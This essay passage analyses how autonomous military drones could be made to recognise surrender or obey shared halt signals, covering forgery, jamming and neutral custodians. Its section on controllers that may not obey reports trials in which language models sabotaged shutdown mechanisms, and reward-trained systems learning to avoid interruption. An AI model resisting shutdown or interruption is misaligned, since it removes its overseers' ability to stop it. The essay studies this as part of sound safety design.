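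The up-and-down movement matters because a soldier with his hands in the air needs to know that the enemy has received the signal, just as a navy that sends a halt needs to know that the other side's drones are obeying it.

Ground robots came later. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's account of a much larger operation in autumn 2026, in which robots dropped behind Russian lines and armored carriers packed with explosives led to the capture of more than 250 troops. People controlled the robots remotely, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026). Russia has publicized similar cases. In June 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that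 a Russian drone had guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions, where he surrendered.

All these accounts come from the side that took the prisoners, which has an interest in encouraging more surrenders. None describes software determining on its own that someone had surrendered. They show that the signal works through a camera when a person is watching the screen. Sparrow's critics of long leashes would want to keep roughly that arrangement.

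Keeping someone nearby to take prisoners may become harder. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, described an assault in November that Russian drones defeated. If any Russians had tried to surrender to the robots, no Ukrainian soldier would have been there to accept.

### Signals made for machines

Software may struggle to interpret a gesture, but it can easily read a radio message in a fixed format. Sparrow therefore considered "surrender beacons", transmitters that would broadcast an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Ships, aircraft and tanks could plausibly carry them, but few infantry soldiers would, and militias almost certainly wouldn't. Weapons would also still have to recognize other signs of surrender unless states agreed that only the beacon counted, and then a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine.

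The most specific proposal of this kind is *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025), from the Human Flag Association, a small Swiss group. The person surrendering would show a white flag or a white light blinking seven times a second, and transmit a tone for seven seconds. An encrypted data packet would give the time, the coordinates and the status "surrendered". The proposal calls the tone an audio signal but puts it at 144 megahertz, which is a radio frequency.

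The system guards against misuse mainly through conditions on whoever installs it. An army would have to sign an agreement with the association, allow technical verification and make the signals traceable. If the association couldn't install the system itself, the army would also have to accept remote monitoring, logs or inspection. Few armies would grant a private group that much access. These rules also wouldn't stop a soldier from switching on the light and then opening fire. A soldier who broadcasts his coordinates to surrender may also reveal his location to his own side, which may regard him as a deserter.

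The proposal names no state that has adopted it. The association's founder, Nardacci (2026), has since argued in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* that deliberately leaving out a workable way to recognize surrender may deserve legal scrutiny, while granting that the law doesn't require any particular design. When a machine decides faster than a person can judge, built-in recognition may be the only safeguard quick enough to help. The same argument supports a halt receiver, though it holds only if the machine can reliably recognize surrender that quickly.

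Other proposals concern hospitals and medics, whom the law protects without any surrender. The cross-frequency emblem in *A Next Generation Protective Emblem* would work in four steps:

1. A hospital constantly broadcasts its position and a secure code by radar.
2. An approaching weapon finds its own position by satellite, then asks a database whether a protected site is there and whether the code is genuine.
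3. The weapon sends a short-range radio query, and an electronic tag at the hospital replies.
4. The weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

The broadcast might reach a missile up to 30 seconds before impact, but the second step fails if the weapon has no link to the database. The proposal would let a person decide unclear cases, which also requires a link.

To limit misuse, the emblem would carry a digital certificate like the ones that prove a website is genuine. A neutral authority, most naturally the ICRC, would issue the certificates and could revoke a single misused emblem or every emblem belonging to one side. A certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple radio tag holds only about one kilobyte, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate.

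For people on the move, the proposal would put a radio tag on every handheld weapon and treat anyone without a tag as protected. That would give every soldier a reason to remove the tag from their weapon. Software could also look for wounded or surrendering people in camera images, but an enemy might work out which postures the software treats as protected and train soldiers to imitate them.

*A Next Generation Protective Emblem* warns that a false emblem could disable autonomous weapons and abort attacks, perhaps with no person involved, and that this makes cheating more tempting than it is with a painted cross. Adding a human check wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the weapon would have to wait for the decision and the target could use the time to shoot it down. Jamming a hospital's broadcast, on the other hand, would remove its protection. The emblem remains a proposal, and using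 it widely would mean adding sensors to existing weapons or retiring them.

The ICRC's own digital emblem has a narrower purpose. It would mark the computers of hospitals and Red Cross organizations so that hackers and their software could recognize and spare them, but it would not stop a drone in flight. The protected organization would display the mark. In one design, from researchers at ETH Zurich, digital signatures show who vouches for the mark, and attackers can check it without revealing themselves. The cross-frequency emblem lacks this advantage, because the weapon has to reveal itself to the hospital it is approaching. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged further work on the digital emblem but did not give it the legal status of the painted cross.

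Sparrow discusses a suggestion by the American weapons engineer John Canning that autonomous weapons might attack only forces that are actively firing. Enemy troops could then stop the attack by ceasing fire, which needs no transmitter and would not be perfidy or otherwise illegal. This comes close to a shared halt, and it is harder to abuse because the sender has to stop shooting for it to work. But the weapon would lose much of its value to an army because it couldn't attack troops moving into position. In the strait, B's landing ships could sail past A's drones as long as the ships held their fire.

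### How abuse destroys the signal, and why that protects it

The rule against faking surrender has survived even though nobody can arrest a soldier for breaking it in the middle of a battle, partly because the enemy stops honoring surrenders after being tricked. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iraqi fighters killed US Marines in at least two ambushes by pretending to surrender. American soldiers then became much more cautious and more likely to shoot Iraqis who didn't follow the expected steps, according to Jasutis and colleagues. In Sri Lanka's civil war, the head of the army said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers often hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters. Few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners, and they shot Tigers on sight.

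Shooting people who genuinely surrender is still a crime, whatever their comrades have done. But a simple calculation shows how quickly trust can collapse. Suppose a soldier gains 1 by accepting a genuine surrender and loses 9 by walking into a false one. If a share f of surrenders are false, accepting is worthwhile only when

(1 − f) × 1 > f × 9, or f < 10%

One trap in nine attempts is enough to make refusal look safer. Fighters who might want to surrender later therefore have a reason to keep their own side honest. Let G be what a side gains from one false surrender and L what it loses each later time the enemy refuses a genuine one. If another occasion to surrender follows each one with probability d, the side should expect d / (1 − d) more occasions. It does better to stay honest if

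G < L × d / (1 − d)

With L at 1 and d at 0.9, a side can expect nine more occasions, so a trick worth 5 isn't worthwhile. With d at 0.8, it can expect only four, and the trick is worthwhile. Such a rule is self-enforcing when occasions to use it are frequent and each trick gains little. The side tempted to cheat must also want the protection. A commander who expects his troops to fight to the death may not care that the enemy has stopped taking prisoners, and the soldiers who suffer for his trick are usually not the ones who chose it.

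Refusing surrenders also harms the enemy, because troops who cannot surrender keep fighting. Sparrow points out that accepting surrender saves lives on the winning side too, which gives both sides a practical reason to preserve the custom.

Drones would change these incentives. A false surrender to a drone might destroy a machine instead of killing several Marines, so the drone's owner could tolerate more false signals. But the owner would also save fewer of its own soldiers by accepting genuine surrenders. If it decided to stop honoring surrenders, it could update a whole fleet overnight, so a trick by a few soldiers in one trench could put thousands of others at risk. Revocable certificates would allow a more limited response than rejecting every surrender.

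A side has to notice the abuse before it can respond, and that may be harder with machines. *A Next Generation Protective Emblem* observes that a drone that spares a target because of a digital emblem may never report it. A photograph can't show a false radio signal. Sparrow adds that a false surrender may leave no evidence if the drone is out of contact and its enemy destroys it.

### Why a halt is not a surrender

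A soldier who surrenders is out of the war unless he escapes or the two sides exchange prisoners, but a navy that sends a halt command keeps its drones, ships and missiles and may use them again within the hour.

Surrender is believable because a soldier gives up his weapon and his freedom in exchange for the enemy's restraint, whereas a state that promises to halt gives up almost nothing. The captor also knows within a few minutes whether the surrender is real. Jasutis and colleagues describe soldiers who keep their guns pointed at surrendering enemies, tell them to approach slowly, restrain them and search them for hidden weapons. After a halt in the strait, nobody from A would board B's ships to disarm them, so A would have to trust B until the halt ended.

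The law also protects people, not equipment. Sparrow sees no moral duty to spare a "surrendered" machine unless human lives are directly at stake. If A's drones held fire in response to a halt, Article 41 would not prohibit B's crewed ships from shooting them down. An agreement on a shared halt would have to create that protection.

The treaty would also need its own rule against trickery. If B sent the halt to cover its landing, its lawyers could argue that this wasn't perfidy under Article 37, because A's drones could not grant legal protection and B had claimed none for its troops. A rule in the ICRC's study of customary law fits better, since it forbids agreeing to suspend combat with the intention of attacking an enemy who relies on the agreement. It is unclear whether a radio signal sent years after the treaty counts as making such an agreement, but the treaty could settle this by banning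 the use of the halt to cover an attack.

The difference in scale further weakens the comparison. When a few soldiers surrender, the battle goes on around them, and the other side usually loses a squad if the surrender is false. An army can survive that and learn to be more careful. A halt would stop a whole fleet, and two navies might use one only once in several years, so a single abuse could let one side take an island before the other could stop honoring the signal.

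Surrender to a machine may come to resemble a halt command, stopping attacks without taking anyone out of the war. Sparrow notes that if a drone accepts a surrender and no soldiers come to take the prisoners, those who surrendered may lawfully pick up their weapons again after a reasonable time. Both sides would know this and would have much less reason to believe the signal. They might come to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

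## Halts by one side's broadcast and halts that need both sides' keys

A unilateral broadcast lets either navy stop a battle without the other's consent, while a two-key design requires both to consent. "Unilateral broadcast" can mean either that B sends a signal that halts both fleets, or that B halts its own fleet and announces this to A's drones, which are built to pause in response.

### A signal that halts both fleets

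Suppose one of B's officers realizes, two minutes into an accidental battle, that nobody ordered it. The officer signs a halt, B's ships broadcast it, and the drones that receive it pass it on. Each drone checks the signature and gives up its permission to attack. Missiles already in flight land during the grace period. The two governments then telephone each other, and when a 30-minute timer runs out, each navy decides whether to switch its drones back on. The halt takes effect even if A's headquarters is confused or cut off, because nobody on A's side has to do anything.

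If B sends a halt in bad faith, for example to cover a landing, the same steps follow. A's officers cannot use their drones for 30 minutes. They then restart the drones from a worse position and can only protest or withdraw B's key before the next battle.

A would want a way to cancel the halt. But if A's officers can cancel it at once, B's signal is only a request, and if they have to wait, B can use the delay. Railways have made a similar choice about passenger alarms. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that an alarm on a modern train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. One train operator still recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in a year, although misuse carries a fine and the passengers had little to gain. A navy could gain much more from misusing a halt, such as control of an island.

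### An announcement that invites a pause

In the other version, B recalls its own drones and broadcasts a signed message saying so. A's drones check that B's have stopped shooting, pause for five minutes, and keep renewing the pause as long as nobody attacks. If B's drones start firing again, or its landing ships cross an agreed line, A's drones can resume attacking immediately. B therefore has much less power over A's fleet. Axelrod recommends a similar approach for cyber conflicts, where a state replies to each hostile move with a slightly milder one.

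It is hard to decide how much evidence A's drones should require before they pause. In the earlier example, each navy has 100 drones and each drone destroys an average of 0.4 enemy drones when it fires. If A's drones fire one more volley while checking the announcement, B loses 40 drones even if it is honest. If they pause on the message alone, B can lie and destroy 40 of A's drones before the survivors fire back. A quicker check shifts risk from an honest sender to the receiver. Both risks are smaller early in the fight, when only a few drones are shooting.

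Human armies have responded poorly to announced ceasefires. In May 2026 Russia and Ukraine each proclaimed a ceasefire around Victory Day, but neither lasted, according to *Dueling Victory Day ceasefires for war in Ukraine collapse almost immediately* (Höller, 2026). By September Ukraine's armed forces said that a ceasefire cannot be unilateral or asymmetrical, according to Militarnyi's *Ceasefire on Front Lines Not in Effect* (2026). Drones might do better if they were built to halt when the enemy announces a ceasefire, since neither army was built to do so. But a military that shares the Ukrainian forces' view of ceasefires would be unlikely to build such drones.

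### Requiring both keys

If a halt needs both sides' keys, an officer on A's side signs a message such as "both fleets halt at 14:05:00" and sends it to B. An officer on B's side adds a second signature, and both navies broadcast the signed message. The drones ignore any halt that lacks either signature, so B can't stop A's drones against A's will. The law of war already treats a ceasefire as a joint decision. Access Now points to Article 36 of the 1907 Hague rules, which defines an armistice as a suspension of military operations by mutual agreement.

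The drawback of requiring both keys is that each side has a veto. If A proposes a halt while B is winning, B can refuse, demand a concession or not answer. B could also keep A's signature and add its own later, when a halt would suit it better. A's message should therefore name an exact time and expire if B hasn't signed by then.

If A proposes a halt during a battle that it thinks is accidental and B refuses, A learns that B now wants the fight, whoever started it. A learns much less from silence, because B's officer may never have seen the message.

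Consent also doesn't stop a side from misusing the pause. In late October 2026, Russia and Ukraine began an agreed six-day ceasefire in Oleshky, a Russian-held town on the Dnipro River. It held for its first 30 hours, according to ABC News' *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds for first 30 hours, officials say* (2026). By November, Altman's *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* (2026) was reporting Ukrainian complaints that Russia had used the time to rotate troops, bring in drones and rebuild positions. The region's military governor said Ukraine had taken about a year to destroy what Russia restored. This is one side's account, but Ukraine had agreed to the halt and came to regret it. A navy that can reject a halt under the two-key design can still misjudge one and agree to it.

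### What two keys add to two recalls

If both governments want to stop, each can recall its own drones. India and Pakistan did roughly this with their whole armed forces in May 2025. Their chiefs of military operations spoke at 15:35 Indian time on 10 May and agreed to stop all military action from 17:00, according to NDTV. bne IntelliNews' *Tensions with India rise again after Pakistan violates ceasefire* (2025) describes reports of gunfire and drones in several Indian states by nightfall. The fighting subsided by the next morning, according to OPB's *India and Pakistan ceasefire shaken by overnight fighting in disputed Kashmir region* (2025). Arab News' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* quotes India's operations chief, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, as saying that such understandings sometimes "take time to fructify".

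The gap between the call and the ceasefire was 85 minutes, far too long for a drone battle that escalates within minutes. A two-key halt could take effect seconds after the last signature. Speed alone doesn't require two keys, since two navies could also agree by hotline to recall their drones at 14:05. But each would then have to trust the other to send its recall. With two keys, the message that stops A's drones is the same one that stops B's, so neither navy can collect the other's halt and withhold its own. (B could still tamper with its receivers, as before.)

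A halt that needs both sides' keys also has another route to drones that have lost contact with their base, because the enemy transmits it too. A could get the same benefit by asking B to relay a recall that only A had signed, but B could then broadcast the recall while its own drones kept shooting. A halt signed by both sides is safer to give an enemy because it binds both fleets.

The last advantage of a halt with two signatures is a common record proving that both navies agreed to the same terms. India and Pakistan had no such proof and disagreed in public about who had asked for the truce. In Oleshky, the two sides had no procedure for recording incidents during the first 24 hours. The Ukrainian negotiator David Arakhamia told 24 Канал and other outlets that they then allowed two drones each to check reports of troop movements. He said he had insisted on video before accusing the Russians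 of anything.

Software could record halts and violations. The Whiteflag Protocol is an open messaging standard for conflict zones that needs no trusted third party. Igboanusi and Kim's *The Use of Blockchain to Facilitate Ceasefire Agreements Enhanced with Military-Grade Communications* proposes a shared ledger that neither side can alter, on which both report violations. At the end, the two sides divide a pool of money according to how well each behaved. A ledger can prove that a state signed a halt, but it can't prove that the state's drone fired afterward. In the paper's design, a violation counts only once a mediator confirms it, and the design assumes that everyone trusts the mediator.

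Both sides have to set this up before a fight, because two navies could hardly exchange keys in the middle of a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that before countries deploy autonomous weapons, they should set up communication protocols that AI systems can use.

### Availability against forgery

Suppose each navy's key is available in time with probability 0.9, meaning that somebody with authority can sign and get the signature out before the battle has grown too large. Suppose also that over the life of the arrangement an outsider manages to forge each navy's signature with probability 0.01. If the two keys succeed or fail independently, the designs compare like this:

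| | A halt is available in time | Somebody can forge a halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Either key is enough** | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 |
| **Both keys are needed** | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |

Requiring both sides' keys makes a forged halt about 200 times less likely than allowing a halt by one side's broadcast, but the halt is then unavailable 19 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

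The earlier adoption test can weigh these differences. It put the chance of an unwanted battle at 0.05, the loss that a halt would avert at 100 and the damage from a forged halt at 200. The broadcast then brings an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.99 × 100, or 4.95, against an expected 3.98 of damage from forgery, a net gain of 0.97. Two keys bring 4.05 against 0.02 of damage, for a net gain of 4.03. But 0.81 is only the chance that both navies *can* sign. If they would both be *willing* to sign in a share a of unwanted battles, two keys are the better choice when

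4.05a − 0.02 > 0.97, or a > 0.24

With these numbers, the two-key design is better if both governments would agree to stop at least about one in four unwanted battles. Halts sent in bad faith would further weaken the case for the broadcast.

The result depends heavily on how easy forgery is. If the chance of forging each signature were 0.001, the broadcast's net gain would rise to 4.55, while two keys could gain at most 4.05, even if both governments always agreed. With each bad-faith halt doing 50 of damage, the broadcast would then be better unless the chance of such a halt was above 1 percent. The case for two keys therefore depends on signatures being easy to forge or the other side sending halts in bad faith, and a navy facing an enemy probably has to assume the latter.

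The independence assumption is doubtful for both columns. One jammer or one damaged satellite could block both signatures. If half of each key's failures had a shared cause, both keys would be available about 85 percent of the time and at least one about 95 percent, so the broadcast would lose much of its advantage. The forgery figure is more sensitive to the assumption. If both navies used the same signing software, and there were a 0.5 percent chance that somebody found a flaw that exposed both keys, the chance of a forged two-key halt would be about 50 times the figure in the table.

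The people holding the keys can also fail together. According to Axelrod, China apparently twice cut off a military hotline for long periods to protest American actions. If a key holder stops answering whenever relations are bad, the key will be unavailable when an accidental battle is most likely. The two sides' willingness to halt, by contrast, tends to move in opposite directions, because the worse a battle is going for one navy, the better it usually looks to the other.

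### When only some drones receive the halt

Neither design works well if the signal reaches only part of the two fleets. Suppose each side has 100 drones, and a halt reaches 90 of A's but only 50 of B's. In the next exchange, B's 50 active drones destroy 20 of A's, and A's 10 destroy four of B's. A loses five times as many drones as B, even though the terms of the halt were the same for both sides.

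Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that confirmation messages can't completely solve this problem. In the standard example, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows why no number of confirmations lets them attack with certainty. Suppose some number of delivered messages were just enough. The general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other would have to attack even if it hadn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning applies to every message before it.

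Two navies that are each afraid to stop alone are in the generals' position. They can reduce the danger by leaving something to chance. In a method that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyze, two computers exchange messages for R rounds:

1. One computer secretly draws a number from 1 to R and sends it along with its messages.
2. Each computer counts how many layers of confirmation it has, such as "you know that I know that you are ready."
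3. At the end, each halts its fleet only if it has received the secret number and its count has reached it.

The two counts never differ by more than one, so only one possible draw can make one side halt without the other. The chance of that is at most 1/R, provided the jammer can't learn the number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better against a jammer that can block any message. The risk is 10 percent with 10 rounds and 1 percent with 100 rounds, which take ten seconds at a tenth of a second each. If at least one message is sure to get through in every round, the theoretical minimum risk falls much faster, by roughly a factor of three per round.

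Two command posts can probably coordinate well enough, but reaching hundreds of separate drones is harder. Drones can relay the signal to each other. A halted drone could still be allowed to shoot at anything attacking it, which would protect A's 90 halted drones but also keep part of the fight going. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early list of coded switches for autonomous weapons, includes one for the cessation of hostilities and another for attacking an aggressor. A halted drone under fire would need a rule for which switch takes priority. The navies could also agree that a halt lapses after a minute if many of the other side's drones are still shooting, though B could then end any halt by keeping enough of its drones firing.

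### Jamming, missing receivers and stalling

A navy that wants the battle to continue can jam the halt signal. This gives it something close to a veto even in the broadcast design, which is supposed to work without its consent. According to Perez, a Victorian railway driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop, and if no further signal followed, had to treat the silence as a sign of danger. Treating silence as a halt would be a mistake in the strait, because anyone who could jam the signal could then halt a fleet without a key.

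Some weapons have no radio receiver, because their designers didn't want to give an enemy anything to jam or hack. No broadcast can stop them, whether it requires one side's key or both. The navies could instead limit how long such weapons run. If each shuts down after 20 minutes, they can keep an accidental battle going for at most 20 minutes after the last launch.

Repeated halts are mostly a problem with the broadcast design. If B could send a 30-minute halt, wait ten minutes and send another, it could keep A's drones idle three-quarters of the time. A quota would help, as suggested earlier. Alternatively, each halt from the same side on the same day could last half as long as the one before, so that even an endless series would total less than an hour. With two keys, A can refuse the next halt, but B can still stall by negotiating over when the current one ends.

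### Controllers that may not obey

The examples so far assume that drones obey valid messages. A drone whose controller was trained rather than programmed with explicit rules may do so less reliably. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that treats a recall as contrary to its objective and keeps fighting.

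That scenario is invented, and the experimental evidence comes from language models at computer tasks. Perez summarizes more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. Some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their work, even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the results for twelve of the thirteen could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also cites a Google DeepMind test in which telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the behavior. This is somewhat reassuring for a halt command, which should be about as clear as an instruction can be, but it is weak evidence of how a controller rewarded throughout training for hitting targets would respond.

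Such a controller could cause trouble without wanting anything. Orseau and Armstrong, whose work Perez also cites, showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, although some training methods prevent this. If engineers tested the halt during training and each halt kept the drone from hitting a target, the drone might learn to fly low behind islands, where the signal is weak.

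Controllers can also obey too readily. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A drone's learned controller should therefore never judge whether a halt is genuine.

Perez concludes that a stop has to rely on controls the system can't alter. A model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out, so it should be stopped in that software or in the hardware beneath it. In a drone, this could be the separate circuit described earlier, which checks the signature and blocks firing regardless of the controller's commands. If the drone attacks by diving on its target, the circuit would have to take over the steering as well as disarm the warhead, because a disarmed 30-kilogram drone can still kill someone. Separate safety circuits can be vulnerable too. Malware found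 in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 was built to reprogram the controllers used only to shut the plant down safely.

### Switching the weapons back on

A drone should give up its permission to attack as soon as it verifies a halt. If it waits 40 seconds to be sure, the shooting in the toy example doubles. Waiting another 40 seconds before it starts shooting again usually does its owner much less harm.

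Slow recovery also keeps a drone near the threshold from switching back and forth, which Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute calls "permission flapping". Engineers avoid this in thermostats by setting the temperature that turns the heating on below the one that turns it off. Oktenli would also base restored permission on current evidence. After a halt, a drone that had identified a patrol boat as a target would have to identify it again, since the boat may have surrendered or an ambulance ship may have taken its place.

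Slow recovery is a weakness if interference can make a drone lose permission. If the drone needs 30 seconds without interference to recover, a one-second burst of noise every 20 seconds will keep it harmless indefinitely. A shared halt avoids this problem if only a signed message can start it and noise has no effect.

How slowly to restart is harder to settle. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a return date, and American regulators let it fly again only after 20 months, with proof that engineers had fixed the fault. No navy would leave a coast without drones on those terms. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends circuit breakers with a quick reset for accidents and, against adversaries, measures that stay in force until somebody has verified that it is safe to lift them. A halt in the strait would involve both an accident and an adversary.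 A timer that ends the halt at a set time, or earlier if both navies agree, seems like a reasonable compromise.

If the fleets are still within range of each other when the timer ends, each has a reason to fire the moment its permission returns, because the first volley destroys 40 drones. The halt should also make the drones move apart. With 20 kilometers between the fleets, a drone flying at 50 meters a second needs almost seven minutes to reach the other fleet, which gives the other navy time to see it coming.

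Each navy should also change the settings that caused the battle. If both restart with the return-fire figures from the toy example, 1.5 and 0.8, the next stray shot will set off the same escalation. The bolder navy can prevent this on its own by lowering its figure to 1.2, which brings the product of the two figures to 0.96.

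## Halts controlled by a neutral third party

A broadcast lets the losing navy stop a fight whenever it likes, and a two-key halt lets the winning navy refuse. A neutral custodian with its own key could help with both problems, because somebody outside the battle would have a say in whether it stops. The two navies could give the custodian one of three kinds of authority:

- Only the custodian can halt the fleets.
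- A halt needs the custodian's signature and that of at least one navy.
- The custodian and the two navies hold one key each, and any two of the three can halt the fleets.

In each case, the drones would accept only a message that stops both fleets, so the custodian could not halt one navy and leave the other shooting.

### What a third key adds

Suppose, as before, that each key holder can sign in time with probability 0.9, and that an outsider manages to forge each signature with probability 0.01. If these chances are independent, the two-of-three rule works when all three can sign or when exactly two can:

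0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

| | A halt is available in time | Somebody can forge a halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Custodian alone** | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| **Custodian and either navy** | 0.891 | 0.0002 |
| **Any two of three** | 0.972 | 0.0003 |

The two-key design scored 0.81 for availability and 0.0001 for forgery risk, while the broadcast scored 0.99 and about 0.02. The two-of-three rule is almost as available as the broadcast and far harder to forge. It also works if the custodian goes offline, because the two navies can sign a halt without it. If every halt needs the custodian, losing contact with it leaves the navies with only their ordinary recalls.

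The 0.972 figure holds only if all three parties are willing to sign. If both navies want to stop in half of all unwanted battles, and only the losing navy does in the other half, a two-key halt works in about 40 percent of unwanted battles. The two-of-three rule works in 89 percent, provided the custodian backs every genuine request, because the losing navy can use the custodian's signature instead of its enemy's.

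With the figures from the earlier adoption test, the two-of-three rule brings a net gain of about 4.4, against 2.0 for two keys. A bad-faith halt brings a loss of 50, so the two-of-three rule is better unless the custodian has more than about a 4.8 percent chance of ever backing one. But this calculation counts every halted battle as a gain, and a navy that was winning might not see it that way.

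### When the custodian sides with the enemy

Under the two-of-three rule, the custodian decides only when the navies disagree. If A is winning, B and the custodian can stop A's drones against A's will. Even an honest custodian would do this, since its job is to stop battles that nobody ordered, including ones that A is about to win. A's government might feel that an outsider had rescued its enemy.

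*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar choice for AI chips with built-in rules that several states could change together. If a change needed only a majority or supermajority, some states could write rules that hurt another, for example by slowing the type of chip it mainly uses. The paper therefore predicts that major states would insist on a veto. It also says a state might give up its veto if it were unsure whether it would ever be in the minority, much as a navy might accept a halt before it knows who will be ahead.

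A 30-minute halt constrains a state less than rules that could restrict its chips for years, so states might push less hard for a veto in the strait. They would probably still push hard, because 30 minutes can decide a battle.

The navies would also have to protect the rule from being changed without their consent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips whose updates can change who approves later updates. If the drones worked this way and any two signatures were enough for an update, B and the custodian could delete A's key. Any change to the list of key holders should therefore need all three signatures, even if a halt needs only two.

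A corrupt custodian might sign a halt in advance for B to use during its landing. An expiry time, as in the two-key design, would prevent this only if the custodian couldn't postdate its signature. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each signer's key inside a device that puts a time or serial number on everything it signs.

### Two locks in Croatia

Public records show no third party that could halt two enemies' weapons in battle, but outsiders have often guarded weapons that fighters had already put down. These cases involve a slightly different power, because the outsiders' job was to keep the owners from fighting again.

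In 1992 the United Nations sent a protection force to parts of Croatia where local Serbs had fought the new Croatian government. The Serb units handed over tanks, artillery and other weapons. The UN stored many of these behind two locks, one controlled by the UN and the other by a local authority, so that in principle neither could open a store alone (Ekwall-Uebelhart, Raevsky and Potgieter, *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, 1996). But the UN troops were lightly armed and were allowed to use force only in self-defense, and the people who had used the weapons lived nearby.

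On 22 January 1993 the Croatian army attacked in the south. The Serbs broke into UN depots, of which there were about 200, and took back their heavy weapons. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues report that the Serbs blamed their casualties on having given up those weapons. Three days after the attack, the UN Security Council demanded that Croatia withdraw and that the Serbs return the weapons. According to the United Nations' *Former Yugoslavia* (1996), the Serbs replied that Croatia had to withdraw first.

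The UN's lock did not stop the Serbs once they decided to break it. Their reason was understandable, because the UN had promised to protect them and had failed to. A navy that keeps its own drones can disable the halt by removing the receiver, even though a digital signature is much harder to break than a padlock.

In western Slavonia, which the UN called Sector West, the UN alone controlled the stored weapons of both Serbs and Croats. After the January attack, Serb commanders there also considered seizing their weapons. The UN's sector commander, General Zabala, and its civil affairs representative spent a tense night persuading the Serb commanders that the UN would protect them. The two then had to persuade the Croats, who had moved forward in response, to go back. The agreement survived because both sides trusted these two people, and nobody can count on such trust in a battle that lasts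 a few minutes.

On 1 May 1995 Croatia attacked Sector West with about 7,200 troops. The Serbs had stored their tanks and artillery under UN supervision and had no time to retrieve and position them. The UN's troops in the sector, a little over 2,000, did nothing to oppose the attack. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues cite reports that UN headquarters had ordered them to leave their posts along the main highway an hour before it began. The weapons might not have saved the sector, which was probably impossible to defend against a determined attack. Still, a government deciding whether to trust a custodian would notice that only the Serbs who broke into the stores got their heavy weapons back in time to use them.

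A custodian backed by more force can do better, at least for a while. In August 1994 Bosnian Serbs took a tank and three armored vehicles from a UN collection site near Sarajevo, and the UN warned of air strikes, the Croatian news agency Hina reported. NATO aircraft struck later that day, and the Serbs returned the weapons. Enforcement worked until May 1995, when, after more seizures and air strikes, the Bosnian Serbs found a way to coerce the enforcers by taking more than 300 UN peacekeepers hostage.

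### Custodians that could only watch

The UN had less power over stored weapons in Nepal than in Croatia, and the arrangement lasted longer. After a ten-year civil war, the government and Maoist rebels agreed in November 2006 to lock up weapons under UN monitoring. The *Nepal Government, Maoist Arms Management Agreement* (2006) required a single lock on each container, supplied by the UN, with the key held by the rebels' site commander. The UN relied on a camera, a device that recorded each time the door was opened, and a siren that sounded if anybody opened it outside an inspection. The government's army locked up an equal number of weapons and kept its own key.

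The rebels could keep up to 525 weapons out of storage to guard their camps. A halt for ships would need a similar defensive exemption, on a larger scale. The UN mission could inspect the stores and report violations, but the United Nations' *Press Statement On UNMIN's Arms Monitoring Mandate* (2009) pointed out that the mission had no enforcement mandate or control role.

UN News' *Diplomats from Security Council members tour barracks in Nepal* (2009) reported that Karin Landgren, the head of the mission, said in October 2009 that there had been few serious violations. Landgren thought the small UN presence reflected confidence that both sides would respect the agreement. That confidence may explain the low number of violations better than the cameras do, because neither army was attacking the other. The mission's mandate ended in January 2011, and the two sides agreed on how to continue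 the monitoring only at the last minute, according to UN News' *Nepal* (2011). If a custodian's mandate ran out during a crisis in the strait, a halt that needed the custodian's key would stop working.

In Northern Ireland, the neutral third party had no control over the weapons. The British and Irish governments set up an independent commission in 1997 to oversee the disarmament of paramilitary groups. It could verify that a group had put weapons beyond use but could not make it do so. In February 2000, days after Britain suspended Northern Ireland's new power-sharing government, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) broke off contact with the commission.

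In June 2000, the IRA let two outsiders, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa, inspect some of its arms dumps. Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) reported that they had made sure nobody could use the weapons without their finding out. A year later, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2001) confirmed that nobody had tampered with the dumps. The IRA could have emptied the dumps at any time, but the inspectors would have found out at their next visit.

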